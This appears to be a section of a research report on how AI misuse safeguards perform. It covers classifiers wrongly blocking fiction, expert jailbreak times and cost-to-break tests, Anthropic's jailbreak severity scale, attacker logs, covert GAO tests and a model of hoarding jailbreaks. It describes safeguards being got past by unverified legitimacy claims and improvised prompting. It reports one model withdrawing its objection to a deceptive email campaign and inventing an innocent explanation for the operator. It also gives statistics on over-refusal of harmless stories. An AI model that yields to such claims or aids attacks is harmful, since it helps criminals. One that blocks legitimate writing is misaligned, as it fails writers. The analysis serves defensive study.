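As attackers get better at imitating ordinary fiction, classifiers become less able to distinguish disguised requests from harmless stories, and they wrongly flag more writers' work. Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless stories vary around 0 and its scores for disguised requests vary around some higher number $s$, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The developer sets the threshold so that the classifier catches 95 percent of the disguised requests. As the disguises improve, $s$ moves closer to 0, and the developer has to lower the threshold to keep catching 95 percent, which puts more harmless stories above it.

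| Distance $s$ between the averages | Harmless stories blocked |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 2 | 36% |

Better disguises reduce $s$, and better classifiers raise it. The change would be hard to see in the overall refusal rate. If stories made up 1 percent of all messages, blocking 9 percent of them would raise that rate by only 0.09 percentage points.

Writers have already run into such refusals. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested how well models help design interactive stories. Claude Fable 5's filter blocked four harmless prompts as forbidden cybersecurity content, and blocked them again on a retry. The prompts concerned a storyline, a set of game rules and two puzzles, and none had anything to do with hacking. Four prompts are too few to give a rate. OpenAI's image model also refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital.

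Some refusals in the benchmark went away when the researchers added a note that the content was fictitious. This is a poor solution because an attacker can add the same note. If a filter takes the note into account, it helps disguise the attack, and if the filter ignores it, the note doesn't help honest writers.

Anthropic has chosen to accept some of these mistakes. Its *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* says it tuned the model's safeguards for robustness first, so harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks on its Opus 5 models also cover files and search results. A novelist who uploads a manuscript could therefore set off a check with a chapter unrelated to the question.

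A false refusal does less harm if another model answers instead. Fable 5 originally passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* names the newer Opus 5 as the fallback. For fiction, the user may lose nothing, since Opus 5 scored 12.04 on Koenitz and colleagues' scale of 0 to 15, Fable 5 scored 11.72 and Opus 4.8 scored 11.62, although another Claude model did the scoring. But businesses that connect to Fable 5 through their own software have to set up the fallback themselves, so their users may just see a refusal.

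Writers may not object to every refusal. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) asked 22 creative writers about refusals of ordinary writing requests and explored whether a refusal could sometimes be useful by making writers do more of the work themselves. But writers can choose that kind of friction, and they haven't chosen it when they are refused because they were mistaken for attackers.

Checking the answer should help most writers. The novelist's request for a scene about a poisoned patient may look suspicious, but the finished scene should contain little for a classifier to flag. A thriller writer who wants accurate chemistry is harder to accommodate, because that writer needs the same text as an attacker, and a classifier can't tell them apart even if it reads the whole exchange. The developer has to answer both or refuse both, unless it knows something about who is asking.

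## What safeguard tests and records of misuse show

Much of the evidence so far comes from running a fixed set of attacks, often on a small model. It also helps to know how long skilled people need to break the best-defended commercial models, and whether real criminals make that much effort.

### Expert time needed to break a model

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes the tests behind the two times that Davies mentioned. The institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. They needed about 10 minutes for one leading model, using a publicly known weakness, and succeeded 98 percent of the time. For another model released six months later, they needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to invent a complex attack, which succeeded 89 percent of the time. The institute expects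 that a novice would need far longer.

Even so, its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The 40-fold increase applies only to biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute also found large differences unrelated to progress over time.

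| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, for the same kind of biological request | 30 minutes | About ten times as long |
| Subject of the request, for the same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Access to the model | 20 minutes (open-weight) | 5 hours (closed) |

Testing only biological requests could make safeguards seem to be improving very quickly, even though safeguards for other subjects may have changed little. Developers sometimes build a classifier for a single subject, which leaves the model's other knowledge less protected. Biological misuse is also easier to block than most other kinds because fewer people have a harmless reason to make such requests.

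More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance ($R^2=0.097$). Capability could still have a real effect that is hard to see because developers differ so much in what they invest in safeguards, but the institute concludes that investment matters most. It adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can read a language or code that a weaker monitoring model cannot. A subtle story could get past the monitoring model in the same way.

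The institute measured only the attacker's effort. Without knowing how much more the developer of the newer model spent on safeguards, it's impossible to say how the offense-defense balance changed. Seven hours of an expert's time is also still cheap, about \$1,400 at an illustrative \$200 an hour, and the resulting jailbreak would work on many requests until the developer blocked it.

### Results from 2026

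The institute's experts were still getting past safeguards in 2026. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reported that they had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. A non-biological request took only 10 minutes in the earlier comparison, so strong safeguards may now cover hacking too. The comparison is rough, since the models were different and the article doesn't specify whether the attack was universal.

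Hours of expert time are also becoming a less complete measure of effort. In February, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program does much of the searching, testers need to count computing power and model calls as well as hours.

FAR.AI, a research organization, tested four leading models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker must spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under \$300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Attackers can choose which model to use, so the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol matter most for tasks that the other two models can't do.

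Cisco, a networking company, found similarly large differences among 15 closed models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that attacks with a single message succeeded between 2.2 and 64.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the range was 7.9 to 88.3 percent, and the models ranked in a different order. In a longer conversation, the attacker can adjust each message to the target's last reply, and a model that writes better might do this more effectively. But a longer conversation also gives the attacker more chances, so the increase doesn't measure writing skill.

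A new release doesn't always resist jailbreaks better than the last one. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the red-team study of three Claude models mentioned earlier, reports attack success rates of 5.76 percent for Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent for Fable 5 and 8.19 percent for Fable 5.1. However, Fable 5.1 faced a different attacker, and the study left out the filters used in production.

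### A higher standard for more capable models

A safeguard that still stops the same share of attacks can become inadequate if a jailbreak of a newer model would do much more damage. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a simulated attack on a well-protected computer network. Both models in the title succeeded in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result indicates what a complete jailbreak might make possible, not how hard it would be to find one.

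Anthropic made a similar judgment about its own safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30, 2026, that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He explained that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

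The statement is credible partly because acting on it was expensive. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the revenue that Anthropic gives up during the pause is part of the defender's investment. Amodei gave no success rates in explaining the pause, but the wording suggests that the models had become more dangerous, not that the classifiers had become weaker. Anthropic still considered its classifiers insufficient, even though they read requests and answers together and held up well in the company's own tests.

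### What makes a jailbreak severe

Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, mentioned earlier, gives a score on each of four axes.

| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | It works on only one software flaw | It works on many tasks and targets |
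| Ease of weaponization | Using it takes great skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialists months, or a trusted tester keeps it secret | It is already public |

The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times as serious as the one below it. Anthropic can raise the final level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but can't lower it.

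Creative ability would probably have the clearest effect on ease of weaponization, meaning how much work remains for an attacker who already knows the technique. A person who writes badly may struggle to adapt a disguise to a new task, but a good writing model could do so in seconds. Better writing could also increase breadth, because an attacker could turn one general idea into a suitable disguise for each of many tasks.

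Stronger creative ability could make disguises easier or harder to discover. A writing model might quickly find a disguise that would have taken a specialist months. But an attacker who can generate a disguise privately doesn't need to get one from a public forum, where defenders would also see it.

The attacker's writing has the least influence on capability gain, which depends mainly on how much the target model knows about hacking. A disguise written in clear language can preserve more of that knowledge than a cipher because it has a lower jailbreak tax (the loss in model performance that a jailbreak causes), but it can't give the model knowledge it lacks.

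Fraud would be different because the persuasive message in a scam is itself the harmful product, so a target model that writes better is more useful to a successful attacker. The severity scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, and Anthropic excludes scams without malware from the scope of its cyber classifiers. A severity scale for fraud would have to count the target's creative ability as a capability gain.

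### What attackers' logs contain

The argument that better writing favors attackers assumes that attackers lack writing skill today. *Keep going bro youve got this*, an August 2026 analysis by Cisco's threat research group, Talos, offers a way to check this using attackers' own requests to AI coding tools. Tools such as Claude Code and Codex store records of what users ask, and some attackers had left these records exposed. Talos collected what it calls a significant number of them but doesn't give a total or a success rate.

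Talos found no sophisticated techniques for tricking the models. Most of the attackers got help after making simple, unverified claims that the work was legitimate. Some operations evaded safeguards more systematically, but they did this through how they organized the work rather than through skilled writing. The evidence of misuse therefore gives little support to the idea that attackers are waiting for a model that can write better disguises for their requests.

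In one attack, the model objected that a bulk email campaign was deceptive, but withdrew the objection after the operator made a single claim about the recipients. It then invented an innocent explanation for evidence that contradicted the claim, so the operator did not have to supply one.

In other cases, models kept refusing, but this didn't always prevent harm. One model helped an operator build a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic, then repeatedly refused to help further. Another refused to look for weaknesses in an app, so the operator switched to a model without safeguards, which completed the work. Better writing might have saved that operator some time, but it wasn't needed to get the work done.

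The operators' technical skill mattered much more. Novices could produce working malicious programs but often couldn't fix or improve them, while experts used the same kind of help to build sophisticated systems. Getting a model's help did not guarantee success. One assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions across two sessions for an operator who was trying to get into streaming and AI services. It found recordings that the operator could play without an account, but its attempt to take control of a server failed. In another operation, an assistant tried about 1.9 million passwords on a website without finding one that worked.

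Some attackers in the logs did want creative writing from models, but mostly for text that people would read. The bulk email operator had a model draft a series of messages that used political loyalties to promote a mobile game, though Talos couldn't confirm that anyone sent them. Another operator was building a chatbot to scam people.

Some of the activity looked like legitimate security research, and Talos often couldn't tell whether a user had permission to test a system. That makes it hard to count how many times the models helped when they should have refused.

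### Covert tests of public chatbots

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether the public chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan physical attacks. Investigators tested two of them with a scenario involving an explosive attack and the other two with one involving the electrical grid. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, all four provided information that could help someone carry out an attack, and each test took less than 12 hours.

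The safeguards reacted every time, for example by refusing or removing information, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO then checked the results through research, visits and interviews with experts. The chatbots combined existing information into a usable plan within hours, which GAO estimates would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They first tried prompts from published sources, all of which failed, and then improvised based on each chatbot's replies. This suggests that adapting to the target mattered more than having a well-known jailbreak. It doesn't show that the investigators wrote especially well, or that a real beginner would have improvised as successfully.

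Four tests are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but they are enough to rule out a very low one. If each test had only a 47 percent chance of success, all four would succeed about 5 percent of the time. The true chance was therefore probably higher than that for similar investigators using the same scenarios and the chatbots of that time. GAO didn't reveal which chatbot gave which results, and the companies have since updated their products.

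The tests also illustrate why safeguards need to consider more than one answer at a time. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to the investigators and judged that only three, or 0.9 percent, fell short of its current policy. GAO judged that the information as a whole was viable for an attack. Both judgments could be right if most of the useful information came from answers that seemed acceptable on their own.

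Banning an account after a jailbreak has produced a complete plan can prevent only later plans. In at least one case, account monitoring was too slow to help, because the company suspended the investigators' account only after the testing had ended. Two other companies deleted parts of the chat history a day later, and GAO couldn't determine whether this was a safeguard or an error.

### Which attackers leave evidence

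Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) points out that the Talos logs came from people who had accidentally exposed them. More careful attackers are less likely to make that mistake, and they may also use more careful methods to get past safeguards.

Recovered logs could mislead researchers by underrepresenting careful attackers. Suppose that there are 1,000 attackers, half of them careful and half careless, and that researchers recover logs from 20 percent of the careless attackers but only 1 percent of the careful ones. They would have logs from 100 careless attackers and 5 careful ones, so less than 5 percent of the attackers in their evidence would be careful. If they then studied 20 of these 105 attackers at random, there would be a 34 percent chance that none of them was careful.

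Even a complete set of logs could understate attackers' skills, because an attacker usually stops trying new approaches once one works. When a simple claim is enough to get help, the logs record only the skill that claim required, not whether the person could have written something better.

Simple claims may also work only where safeguards are weak or deliberately permissive. Most of the activity that Talos studied involved computer security, where the same request can come from a criminal or from someone paid to test a system. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to testers, so developers have often allowed them. Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5's stricter classifiers to block penetration testing and similar work until it has better ways to restrict access to people it can trust. Under that policy, a claim of permission alone shouldn't change the outcome, and an attacker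 would need to conceal the nature of the work.

So writing skill could become more useful to attackers as safeguards improve. The people in the logs had little use for it, but if safeguards blocked simple claims, only attackers who could write more convincing ones would still succeed by their own writing. Some of the others would buy or copy a working jailbreak, and some would switch to an open-weight model.

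### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

Skilled attackers may also have a reason not to use their best methods yet. Every use of a jailbreak gives the developer a chance to notice and block it, while the same jailbreak could be worth more against a later, more capable model. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post, presents a simple model of this choice. If $h$ is the half-life of a jailbreak in months and $\tau$ is the time it takes for models' capabilities to double, the expected value of waiting $\Delta$ months is

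$$U(\Delta)=2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)$$

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is how much a working jailbreak would be worth compared with today. Each doubling of capability adds one unit of value. The best time to wait is

$$\Delta^*=\max\left(0,\ \frac{h}{\ln 2}-\tau\right)$$

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, based on measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete. The half-lives in the following table are illustrative.

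| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 3.4 times |

If jailbreaks keep working for a year or more, a patient attacker gains a lot by waiting, and tests against publicly known attacks would make current safeguards look stronger than they are. Some capable attackers may not have started looking for jailbreaks, because models are not yet useful enough to them.

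This argument is theoretical, however, and doesn't show that anyone is hoarding. It assumes that attackers are patient and that nobody else will profit from the same opportunity first. Many criminals need money now. If an attacker with a 12-month half-life also values a profit a year from now at half the same profit today, the effective half-life falls to six months, and the best time to wait falls from 13 months to 4.4. The people in the Talos logs, who were mining cryptocurrency and stealing passwords, seem unlikely to have waited long, though an intelligence agency might.

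In the model, an attacker also can't replace a jailbreak once it is blocked. If better writing models could easily produce a new one each time, attackers would have little reason to save the jailbreaks they had. Creative ability could therefore reduce hoarding even as it made attacks easier to produce. Developers would see more of the available methods in use, but blocking any one of them would matter less.

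Public reward programs are more vulnerable to hoarding than tests by government experts, who have no reason to hide their best attacks from the developer. For example, someone who found a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's first classifier prototype could have kept it secret if they expected it to be worth more than the reward when used against a later model.
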